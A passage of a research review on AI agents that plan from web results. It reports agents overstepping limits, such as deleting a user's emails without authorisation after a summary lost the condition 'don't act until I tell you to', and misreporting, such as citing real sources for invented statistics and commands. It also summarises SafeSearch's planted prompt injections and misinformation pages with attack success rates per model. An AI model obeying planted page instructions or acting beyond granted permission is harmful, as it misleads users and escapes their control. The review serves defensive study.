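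SafeSearch includes a case only if an agent using Qwen3-8B produced the bad outcome with the unreliable page and avoided it without the page, which partly explains Qwen3-8B's high attack success rate (ASR). In a separate test with advertising cases, GPT-5-mini had an ASR of 6.2% on cases that had fooled only Qwen3-8B, and 30.9% on cases that had also fooled GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. An attacker who tests pages on a strong model could probably create pages that are more effective than SafeSearch's average page.

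Small differences between models mean little, because GPT-4.1-mini with tool calling had an ASR of 77.8% in the main test but 66.6% in another test with what appears to be the same setup.

Users of these agents might not notice anything wrong. A model rated how helpful each answer would seem to a user, without checking its facts. With tool calling, the average score was 91.4 out of 100 when all the results were real and 92.2 when they included the unreliable page.

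### False claims, instructions and procedures

In all three scaffolds, agents were more likely to repeat false claims than to obey planted instructions. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) for each risk.

| Scaffold | Misinformation | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Search workflow (17 models) | 72.9% | 55.3% |
| Tool calling (17 models) | 61.4% | 45.5% |
| Deep research (5 models) | 57.1% | 10.5% |

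The gap was widest in the deep research scaffold, probably because one model call answers each smaller question and another writes the final answer from those replies. An instruction on a web page can easily get lost, since it affects the final answer only if the first call obeys it or copies it out. A false claim looks like a finding, which is what the first call is supposed to pass on. If this explanation is right, a planning pipeline that summarises pages before planning would also stop many instructions but let false advice through.

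Some models had learned to resist instructions in web pages but not false claims. In the search workflow, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attack success rate of 36.7% for prompt injection and 92.8% for misinformation. A model can learn to treat instructions in a web page as suspicious, but a false claim about a new product has no similar warning sign.

The misinformation cases may be unusually hard, though. One query asks, one-sidedly, what evidence supports the claim that a new migraine drug called Neurozap damages the liver. The drug appears to be made up, so the real search results could hardly contradict the unreliable page. Questions about real products would usually return some better information. But the researchers generated 883 candidate cases to get 60 usable ones for prompt injection, compared with 318 for misinformation. Most of the injection candidates failed the selection, so the gap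 between typical cases may be wider than the table suggests.

The harmful-output cases are the closest to planning from web results. Dong and colleagues give two example queries, which ask how to make a homemade pesticide and a water steriliser. GPT-5 with tool calling did worst in this category. Its ASR was 13.3%, compared with 8.3% for misinformation and zero for prompt injection. The difference between 13.3% and 8.3% is only about three cases out of 60, so it may be chance. But procedures are plausibly harder to check, because one dangerous step can sit among many correct ones.

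SafeSearch evaluates only the final answer, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would carry out such a procedure. It also excludes long-outdated pages, a very ordinary kind of bad source, because Dong and colleagues considered it unrealistic to put one old page next to several current ones. That is reasonable for news or product recommendations, but old and new pages of software instructions often appear together, as in the PostgreSQL example.

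### More results, or fewer?

An agent's developer can choose how many search results the model receives. SafeSearch always adds exactly one unreliable page, however many real results there are. When Dong and colleagues reduced the number of results, the ASR went up, because the unreliable page made up a larger share of what the model read. More results therefore seem to reduce the effect of a poor page, but in ordinary use they also raise the chance of getting one. By the formula above, that chance is 12% with three results and 36% with ten.

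More results therefore make the agent more likely to read something bad, but also give it more good pages to compare that with. Which effect is larger depends on how well the model compares pages. Extra pages could help a lot if the model looks for disagreements between them, but they help little if it mostly trusts whatever it reads.

The position of the unreliable page mattered less. With GPT-4.1-mini in the search workflow, the ASR was 94.6% when the page came first, 90.1% when it was in a random middle position and 90.5% when it came last. Ranking still matters in practice because a page that ranks too low never reaches the agent.

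In controlled tests by the software company Salesforce, about 80% of queries returned exactly the false answer that a planted page was meant to produce. The share fell to nearly a quarter when the collection also contained more than 100,000 clean documents and the planted page had to compete with them for a place in the results. SafeSearch skips this competition by placing the page directly in the results.

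The ASR of 90.5% is the rate after an agent has received a page written to cause a particular bad outcome, so it does not mean that nine in ten ordinary searches end badly. Multiplying it by the 20% chance of finding a content-farm page would not give a real-world rate either, because most content-farm articles aren't written to cause such an outcome and may be harmless. Dong and colleagues describe their tests as a way to find the lower bound of an agent's safety.

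The results also date from September to November 2025, so they cover no models from 2026. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the ASR in the search workflow fell from 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, to 18.9% for GPT-5-mini, released that August. Current models may well be harder to fool. But scaffolds often use small, cheap models to read and summarise pages, as the early Auto-GPT did, so the weakest model in the pipeline may be the one that reads the bad page.

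### A warning and a filter

Dong and colleagues tested two simple defences in the search workflow. The first was a reminder, added to the agent's instructions, that some websites might be unreliable. Developers often use this kind of warning, but it barely helped.

GPT-4.1-mini then checked the search results and removed any it judged unreliable before the agent saw them. This filter cut the attack success rate (ASR) by about half in the two agents tested. It caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages, mostly because little had been done to make them look trustworthy. The model that wrote them had not been told to make them persuasive or hard to detect. In another test, asking for more persuasive pages raised the ASR noticeably, so the filter might catch fewer pages from a determined attacker.

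GPT-4.1-mini could therefore recognise some unreliable pages when that was its only task, but it still used such pages when answering a question, even with a reminder. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. One likely reason is that the filter automatically deletes any page the model calls unreliable. With a reminder, the model has to keep the warning in mind while it tries to write a helpful answer, and the bad page may contain the information it needs.

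The gap explains only part of the problem. The filter missed more than half of the unreliable pages, so an agent that rejected every page GPT-4.1-mini flagged would still use many unreliable ones. A better model might catch more, but it would add cost to every search.

Search companies could also remove bad pages before agents receive them. In the WebSec results, the worst service returned known-malicious results at almost three times the rate of the best, so the choice of service seems to make some difference. But every service returned some, and search companies have little reason to remove legitimate pages that are out of date.

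A planning agent's filter also has to keep useful pages. The share of bad pages it catches doesn't measure how many good ones it removes, and losing the official documentation could harm a plan more than keeping a content-farm article. Filtering by date can also remove useful pages. It would have removed the 2019 blog post from the PostgreSQL results, but also the 2010 spreadsheet manual that still helped the agent in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

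## What is lost or changed when a model summarises the results

Even if a filter removes every bad page from the PostgreSQL results, the planner in an agent that works like Agent S receives an answer another model wrote from the good pages, not the pages themselves. That rewriting can make a correct procedure wrong.

A summary has to leave things out, and in a procedure that may include a short clause that makes a step safe. In the PostgreSQL example, the summary kept the instruction to delete the old data but left out the advice to wait. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a proposal for writing down company procedures for coding agents, counts prohibitions and known ways to fail as part of the procedure. A summary that contains only the steps lacks these parts but still looks complete.

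The model can also merge two methods that don't work together. pg_upgrade can link to the old files instead of copying them, which is faster and takes less disk space, but the user then can't safely go back to the old version once the new server has started. If one page recommends linking and another recommends keeping the old data as a fallback, a summary may recommend both. The fallback would not work, even though both recommendations came from good sources.

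Pages may also disagree. If one says to delete the old data immediately and another says to wait a week, the model may pick one answer without mentioning the other. The planner then has no sign that anything needs checking. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that records such disagreements and scores the quality of its sources, but warns that citations can still drift from what the sources say.

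A summary can also omit which page each claim came from. The guideline in Agent S, for example, doesn't mark the source of any of its advice.

### Faithful summaries can be wrong

A faithful summary repeats the errors in the retrieved pages, as happened with the outdated script in the PostgreSQL plan. A model that knew the script no longer existed might have replaced it with the current command. The summary would then have been correct but unfaithful, because no retrieved page supported the replacement.

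Checking a summary against its source pages doesn't show whether the advice is right, so somebody also has to check the pages themselves. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

Researchers have measured faithfulness in research reports, edited documents and agents' notes to themselves, but these studies did not cover task lists. Writing a task list also requires a model to condense or rearrange text without changing its meaning, but omissions have different consequences. A missing citation makes a report harder to trust, but it would not change what an executor does. A missing condition can matter much more in a task list than in a report.

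### Conditions that disappear

The clearest evidence on how summaries lose conditions comes from compaction. When an agent's history gets too long for the model's input, the scaffold has a model summarise it and then drops most of the original.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion, with the condition "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

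Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the condition. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the condition. Repeating the condition after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting emails.

Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions with coding agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Summaries of web instructions might also lose prohibitions more often than steps, since the planner searches for how to do something.

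These conditions came from users, not web pages, and the histories were long. In broader tests with about 100,000 tokens of text (roughly 75,000 words), Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of the conditions on average. With 10,000 tokens, summaries kept about 90% in one set of histories. A summary of a few short pages should therefore lose fewer conditions than these averages suggest.

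Summaries can also add permissions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied the notes that small open models wrote for themselves during simulated office and coding tasks. In one case, a colleague approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still described the change as approved. In new tests with two models, 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries contained permissions that the record did not support, and 1.2% and 2.4% contained unsupported restrictions.

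To see whether the false permissions mattered, Chu replaced them with neutral text and ran the agent again from the same point. The number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set. Chu pooled the first set of runs after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Rewriting the same text several times

In Agent S, advice from the web goes through several model calls before it becomes a click. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how repeated rewriting changes a document. They gave models real documents from 52 fields, with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and then merge the files in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger.

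The table shows how closely the documents matched the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 4 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 93.5 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 29.6 | 14.7 |

In tests by Laban and colleagues, the three strongest models lost about 25% of the content over 20 edits. A planning pipeline has fewer rewrites, so the scores after two or four edits are a closer comparison. The comparison is still imperfect because the researchers told the models to preserve everything, while a summary is supposed to leave things out.

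The kinds of error may carry over better than the rates. About 80% of the damage came from a few pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, while other pairs left the document nearly perfect. So a plan that looks right in most places can still contain a serious error.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. An altered number or setting is harder to notice than a missing paragraph. Splitting, merging or sorting a whole document was also harder for the models than making local changes, and combining several web pages is this kind of edit. Irrelevant documents in the input made the results worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 with them and 77.8 without them.

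### One page or several

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured errors at each stage between a web search and a finished report. It covered three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In these systems, a searcher extracts or summarises web text, researchers write notes, and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the first draft.

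Checking a late sentence against the original pages would show that something had gone wrong, but not where. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tested each agent only against the text it had received. An agent that faithfully repeats an earlier agent's error passes this test. For each sentence that needed a citation, a judge model, GPT-5 mini, did the following:

1. It copied out every passage in the agent's input that supported the sentence. If the passages did not fully support it, the sentence was a *hallucination*.
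2. It removed passages without citations. If the rest no longer supported the sentence, the mistake was *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looked for citations on the sentence itself. If there were none, the mistake was *uncited output*.
4. It kept only passages whose citations the sentence had carried over. If these were not enough to support it, the sentence had *insufficient citations*.

When a passage was copied directly from a page, the judge only checked whether the full page supported it, since removing the context can change a passage's meaning.

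To check the judge, two people labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled any disagreements. The judge matched the human labels for 76% of the sentences. This agreement is high enough to compare very different error rates, but small differences mean little.

The researchers ran each system on 20 research tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task. The table shows the share of sampled sentences with mistakes.

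| Text tested | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of all results for a query | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Models made far fewer mistakes when summarising one page than several. AI-Q's summaries of whole searches most closely resemble what Agent S gets from Perplexica. The search service Tavily writes these summaries from only three results, and 62.0% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake.

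The comparison with AI-Q's copied passages exaggerates the difference, because the test for those passages was easier. MS-Agent's one-page summaries are a fairer comparison, although MS-Agent copies very short pages whole, which may have lowered its 0.9% figure.

Hirsch and colleagues think model strength explains much of the remaining variation. TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b at every stage, and its one-page summaries had many more mistakes than MS-Agent's. In AI-Q, the planner, which outlines the report, gets the same kind of search results as the researchers but uses a much stronger model, GPT-5.2. The planner made mistakes in 22.0% of sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researchers. The planner's figure doesn't count missing citations, but this can't explain the whole gap, because hallucinations alone affected about 56% of the researchers' sentences.

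Model strength can't be the whole explanation, though. In MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano, the system's weakest model, summarised single pages, while the stronger GPT-5 mini wrote the notes and drafts, which had far more mistakes. TrajectoryKit used the same model for page summaries and notes, yet its error rate rose from 14.9% in summaries of single pages to 50.0% in notes. Combining sources therefore seems to be hard in itself. The researchers did not swap models within a system, so they could not separate the effect of model strength from the difficulty of combining sources.

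### Why the last writer gets most of the blame

Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors backwards from the finished reports. For each sentence that its citations did not support, they checked the orchestrator first. If it had made no mistake, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the text. In AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher agents, even though the researcher agents made mistakes far more often.

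One reason is that the orchestrator writes the whole final report, while many of the researchers' sentences never get into it. The method also stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and doesn't count the invention.

Most of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were also missing or incomplete citations, and about 30% were hallucinations. In one case, it correctly reported that Warren Buffett's company expected to keep most of its major holdings, but left out the link to his 1992 letter. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. These mistakes make a claim harder to check without making it false. A claim labelled a hallucination can still be true, because the label only means that the agent's input didn't support it.

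TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its final reports, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Its reports still scored about as highly as MS-Agent's on a standard quality measure.

In one AI-Q error, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling automatic scaling in Google's Kubernetes service, which runs programs across many machines. The agent cited Google's documentation, but the procedure included command options that weren't in it. The orchestrator turned the procedure into a vaguer recommendation and kept the link. In a task list, such a step would appear well sourced. Recording sources exposes this kind of invention only if somebody opens the page and checks for the command.

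### Working links and unsupported claims

A working link to a page on the right topic is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions with cited reports. A program extracted each claim and its link, and a judge model compared the claim with the linked page. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

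The researchers then changed how many times two of the models could use tools such as search. The table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

More searching made both models' citations less reliable, and the effect was much larger for GPT-5.4. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine more text. In SafeSearch, however, adding genuine results made one bad page less influential. So an agent that reads more may be harder to mislead with a single page, but more likely to misreport what it has read.

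These percentages are not rates of false claims, because the judge also failed a claim if the page didn't mention it or the evidence was uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including some that the model may not have meant it to support.

Other tests found fewer problems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tested financial reports, found that readers could not verify 10% to 20% of claims from their citations. In one report, an agent wrote that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The authority's page, which the agent cited, gave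 the date as 3 November.

An agent can also misreport the address of a page it has read. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator found the right page about a fellowship but gave a slightly different address. Human reviewers of the benchmark's answers distinguished such broken links from wrong claims with correct links. In a planning pipeline, a broken link would make a good step look unsupported, and a wrong claim could lead to a bad step that cites a valid link.

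### Keeping the original wording

Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple changes to AI-Q separately, each on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator the original passages from the pages the researchers had cited instead of the researchers' notes, which were the system's least reliable text. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Claims supported by their citations | Citations that were relevant | Report quality |
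|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Original passages | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Citation instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points without a clear loss of quality. The standard errors were between three and four points, so some or all of that gain could be due to chance. The evidence is somewhat better for a gain in relevant citations, which rose by 6.5 points with the original passages.

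The orchestrator mostly followed the citation instruction, and sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors. But citation mistakes of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so many of the remaining errors involved incomplete citations or claims that relied on uncited notes. In a task list, the instruction might produce more links without making the steps much safer.

Original passages seem more useful for planning than summaries because they can preserve the exact command and its conditions. The planner would still have to combine the passages, but it could compare the wording of different pages. A person reviewing the steps could also read the relevant passage next to each one instead of searching through several pages.

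Wang and colleagues tested another way to protect the user's conditions, in which a separate extractor collects them and adds them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the conditions. A planning pipeline could do the same with warnings on web pages, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this. The extractor would have to keep each warning with the right step and method. For example, the warning about going back to the old PostgreSQL version applies after linking the files but not after copying them.

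## Missing, invented and unsuitable steps in the task list

A web page explains how people usually do something, and its author doesn't know who will follow the instructions or on which computer. Even if a summary of the page keeps every warning, the planner still has to turn it into a task list of commands for one agent on one machine. That means choosing an order, filling in what the page leaves out, and fitting the general advice to that machine and its user.

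Research on automated planning offers a precise way to say when such a list works. Each step has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which are true afterwards. Let *S*₀ be the state of the computer at the start and *S*ᵢ its state after step *i*. A plan with *n* steps works if:

- the preconditions of each step *i* are true in *S*ᵢ₋₁, the state that the earlier steps produced
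- the user's goal is true in *S*ₙ

A missing step can leave a later precondition false, and an unsuitable step has a precondition that is false on this computer.

Web instructions seldom state their preconditions, and they may not describe actions in the order they should be done. For example, a warning about step 2 may come at the end of the page. Some sentences describe options, such as "you can also compress the backup", which the planner has to turn into steps or leave out.

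The planner also has little information about *S*₀. A screenshot shows that a program is open, but usually not which edition it is or what the user has permission to change. In the PostgreSQL example, the checksum setting was also not visible.

A plan can meet both conditions and still do harm, because users rarely list everything they want left alone. For example, a plan to free disk space might delete the only backup.

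### Correct instructions that the agent could not carry out

In *UI-Evol*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the instructions that Agent S2 gets from the web for 50 OSWorld tasks, sampled from different programs. They counted the instructions as correct if a person with no prior knowledge of the program could complete the task using only them. The instructions were correct for 45 tasks (90%), but the best agent's success rate was only 41%.

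The researchers give three reasons for the gap. Some instructions left out intermediate steps that a person would take without being told. One subtask, which was only to summarise a column and adjust the cell reference, misdirected the agent. Other instructions were written for a starting state that didn't match the task, and others took a needlessly difficult route.

In one task, an agent failed to capitalise every word in a LibreOffice Writer document because the web instructions gave a difficult method, selecting the text by clicking and dragging. On its first try, the agent selected only part of the text. On its second, it dragged the selected text to the end of the passage, which also left the document out of order. The keyboard shortcut Ctrl+A would have selected everything at once.

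Dragging is reasonable advice for a person, who can see that the selection stops short and try again. So a step has to suit the executor as well as the computer and the user. This also makes review harder, because a person checking the list would probably approve the dragging step, which would work for them.

The difference between 90% and 41% is imprecise. The 90% comes from 50 cases, so the true share of correct instructions could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The two percentages may also describe different sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues don't say which tasks the 41% covers, but it doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 45 or 50, and it is well above Agent S2's average on all of OSWorld (19.5% with GPT-4o and 25.6% with OpenAI's o3).

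The agents are also old and could take only 15 steps per task. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a 2026 model with a 50-step limit did far better even without a tutorial. Current agents can probably follow the same instructions much better.

UI-Evol is a method for repairing the instructions after a first attempt. A model compares the screenshots before and after each step and records what happened, which may differ from what the agent meant to do. A model then compares this record with the web instructions. It judges whether the agent finished the task, looks for where the agent departed from the instructions, and checks whether the agent tried another route. It then rewrites the instructions and gives reasons for the changes. In the Writer task, it replaced dragging with Ctrl+A.

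The new instructions raised Agent S2's success rate from 19.5% to 22.0% with GPT-4o and from 25.6% to 28.4% with o3, or about nine or ten more tasks out of 369. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the gains are larger than the variation between runs, so they are probably real. But with GPT-4o, success on tasks in the operating system itself fell from 51.4% to 47.2%.

These gains come from trying the same tasks a second time. A user who needs something done once doesn't benefit, and on a real computer the first attempt may already have damaged the document. The method also uses the web instructions as its reference, on the grounds that they are mostly correct. If they are wrong, the model may count a sensible departure from them as the agent's mistake.

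### Good plans, poor execution

Agents still failed more than 70% of the OSWorld tasks after the repair, which suggests that the instructions were only part of the problem. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested this by giving agents good plans and measuring how well they carried them out. The test used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. Experts had already marked the points an agent had to reach in each task. A model turned these into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand.

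These plans were nearly ideal, but OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano completed every step in only 38.5% of them and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

In the logs, 34.2% of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. In 10.4% of the failures, it repeated one action more than three times. In one case, a step in the plan was to filter by the Safety department, but the agent clicked a button labelled "Safety" that led to a page about the company's safety practices.

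The agent also invented web addresses. When it went directly to an address instead of clicking a link, the page did not exist in 32.0% of cases. These addresses were not in the plan. The executor made them up later, so a person who had approved every step in the task list would not have seen them.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck, but they tested only three small, cheap models, which read web pages as text without screenshots. A stronger model might click the right button far more often, and then the quality of the plan would matter more. GPT-5-nano also judged the results, and it agreed with human reviewers on 43 of 50 final outcomes. That is enough agreement to show that most tasks failed, but the exact rates are uncertain.

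Aghzal and colleagues report that success rose substantially when the agent could write one new plan after a failed step. The new plans resembled the human ones less than the old plans had, but agents could carry out more of their steps. Trying the website had given the planner information about the actual state of the page that was missing from the original instructions.

### How models fill the gaps

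Aghzal and colleagues also had models write their own plans for the same websites. The planner saw the task and the current page but no search results, so the plans show what a model adds from its own knowledge. GPT-5-nano wrote one set of plans in ordinary language and another in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that lists each step's preconditions and effects.

| Comparison with the human plans | Ordinary language | PDDL |
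|---|---|---|
| Human steps that match one model step | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps that the model split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps that the model covered only in part | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps missing from the model's plan | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The planner added far more steps than it left out, with roughly 1.6 extra steps per plan and one missing step in every eight plans. The human plans had about three steps on average, and the ordinary-language plans had five and a half.

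Many extra steps are harmless. For a task about a video game guide, the model added a fallback search in case the first one found nothing suitable. But an extra step gives the executor another chance to make a mistake, and it may do work the user never asked for. For a task to find deals at an amusement park, the human plan had two steps, while the model's had five and ended with a report on each deal's discount, eligibility rules and how to redeem it.

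Writing the plans in PDDL roughly halved the share of extra steps, and agents carried out the PDDL plans almost as well as the human ones. Having to state preconditions may discourage a model from adding steps it can't justify. But the preconditions may still be false, because a planner can write that the user is logged in when nobody has checked.

The human plans contained only the essential points, so a low rate of missing steps is not very reassuring. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *How2Everything*, using complete procedures from the web. They started with 980,000 tutorial pages on 14 topics, including cooking, law and electronics. GPT-4.1 extracted the goal and steps from each suitable page. They kept only procedures with 5 to 15 steps, and GPT-4.1 removed those that were nonsensical or whose steps could go in any order. It then made each goal more specific and listed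 the materials needed. The result was 351,162 procedures, 7,000 of which became the benchmark.

In the test, a model receives the goal, the materials and the number of steps, but not the web page, and must write exactly that many steps. Another model compares its answer with the procedure from the page and looks for a *critical failure*. Chang and colleagues define this as any departure that would prevent the user from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable, such as a missing step, an unnecessary action, a contradiction or severe vagueness. The score is the share of procedures without a critical failure.

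One task was to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. The web procedure included a 30-day wait for the other owners to say whether they wanted to buy the share. The model's version went straight from notifying the owners to the sale. Every step looked normal, so only someone who knew about the waiting period would have noticed that it was missing. Other procedures left out cooking times, gave wrong values or contradicted themselves. One included a step to cut a board into five equal pieces and a later step to stack them with the largest on top.

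The table shows the scores of three small open models before and after Chang and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded procedures that passed the judge.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3% | 37.9% |

Even after training, more than half of each model's procedures had a critical failure. Larger models generally did better, and Chang and colleagues found a noticeable gap between open and proprietary models. Procedures with more steps were consistently harder.

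Training a model on the right page helped only a little. The researchers gave two Olmo models extra training that repeated some of the source pages up to ten times. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on procedures from those pages rose by at most 3.3 percentage points, and the 32-billion-parameter model's by at most 6.1. A planner that fills a gap from memory can therefore get the procedure wrong even if its training text contained the correct version, which is a good reason to give it the page itself.

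The scores depend on the judge, a small model that Chang and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-5. On 200 procedures, the judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 80.5% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 83.0% of the time. The judge wrongly passed about a fifth of the faulty procedures and failed about a fifth of the good ones. If those rates held for the whole benchmark, human reviewers would pass about 30% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's procedures, rather than the 38.5% the judge passed. This estimate is rough because the judge seems to make fewer mistakes on very bad procedures. It passed almost none from a 1-billion-parameter model early in that model's training.

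Human reviewers also had trouble judging the procedures. Their agreement was 0.59 on whether a procedure had a critical failure and only 0.31 on where the first failure was, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wordier steps could also get a better score without adding information, so the researchers controlled the length of the answers. A detailed task list may likewise look more reliable than it is.

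Chang and colleagues excluded procedures that involved clicking through software or depended on a particular product, because these are hard to verify and go out of date. Agents that operate computers mostly do those tasks, so the benchmark can't give an error rate for planning pipelines. Its evidence concerns the kinds of mistakes models make without a page to check against.

### Tutorials for a slightly different task

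If memory is a poor source of procedures, the planner needs a page or video about the right task. *GUIDE* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds tutorial videos on YouTube and turns them into instructions for an agent. The system uses subtitles to discard videos that don't demonstrate software and to rank the rest, and keeps at most two. A model then compares successive frames of a video to infer what the person did between them. Another model call uses this record to write a description of the workflow and a guide to the buttons and menus involved.

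A tutorial can supply a step that the model would otherwise guess by analogy. The free image editor GIMP has its brightness setting under the Colors menu, but a model may assume it is under Image, as in Adobe Photoshop. The plan would then contain an invented step that looks normal to a Photoshop user.

The table shows success rates on 361 OSWorld tasks.

| Agent | Without tutorials | Workflow only | Workflow and guide to buttons |
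|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 | 37.1% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.9% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| Agent S3 | 50.2% | – | 54.7% |

The workflow accounted for most of the gain, but Aghzal and colleagues' finding that execution matters most can also be true. The workflow helps when the model doesn't know a program well. In GIMP, the complete instructions raised Seed-1.8's score from 26.9% to 42.3%. Even with the tutorials, Seed-1.8 failed more than half of all the tasks, and poor execution could explain many of those failures.

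How the system presents a tutorial also matters. When Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the step-by-step record of the same videos without rewriting it, the agent completed only 32.0% of the tasks, compared with 39.7% for the rewritten version. The 32.0% is also slightly below the model's score without tutorials, but that comparison is less reliable because the score without tutorials comes from the model's developers and a different set of runs. A record of somebody else's clicks includes details of their file and screen, which the agent has to separate from the general method.

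A tutorial on a related task can send the agent in the wrong direction. Three reviewers rated 300 of the selected videos and found that 77% matched the task directly, 19% matched in part and 4% did not match. Xie and colleagues describe four failures, all in GIMP or with image files:

- **Print resolution.** The task was to improve an image's visual quality without making the file larger. The video explained how to change the print resolution. The agent opened that setting, found that the image was already at 300 pixels per inch, and wasted eight steps before trying something else and failing.
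- **Colour profiles.** The video showed someone downloading colour profiles in a web browser, but the task needed only GIMP. The agent opened Chrome to look for the files and used up all 50 of its steps.
- **File conversion.** The task was to convert a raw camera file to JPEG. The video covered the installation of darktable, a program for processing such files. The agent spent 13 steps on terminal commands to install software and then failed.
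- **Slides.** The video was an animated slide show, so the guide described title cards and navigation buttons that don't exist in GIMP. The agent fell back on what it already knew and failed.

Xie and colleagues don't say whether the agent would have completed these four tasks without a tutorial, so the videos may not have caused the failures, though they clearly caused the wasted steps.

The agent's instructions described the tutorial as a reference and told the agent to trust the screenshot if the two disagreed. Such a warning works best when the mismatch is visible. The agent removed the mismatch by opening Chrome, because the screen then showed a browser, as the tutorial had described.

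Installing software to convert a file is a larger error than opening the wrong menu, but the benchmark only records that the task failed. On a user's own computer, the agent could leave behind a program nobody asked for after following an accurate tutorial with no malicious purpose.

### Invented package names

The clearest measurements of invented steps come from programming. A task list for a coding agent often includes installing a *package*, a bundle of ready-made code, by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package name is much easier to test than a menu name or a cooking time because a researcher can look it up in the registry.

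Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invented package names in 2024 and found that models with openly available weights did so considerably more often than commercial ones. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five of the leading models of 2026. The models generated 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript tasks, and he looked up the package names in the live registries with two independent checks. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. This is about the same rate as for the commercial models in 2024, and the open models in the new test no longer did worse.

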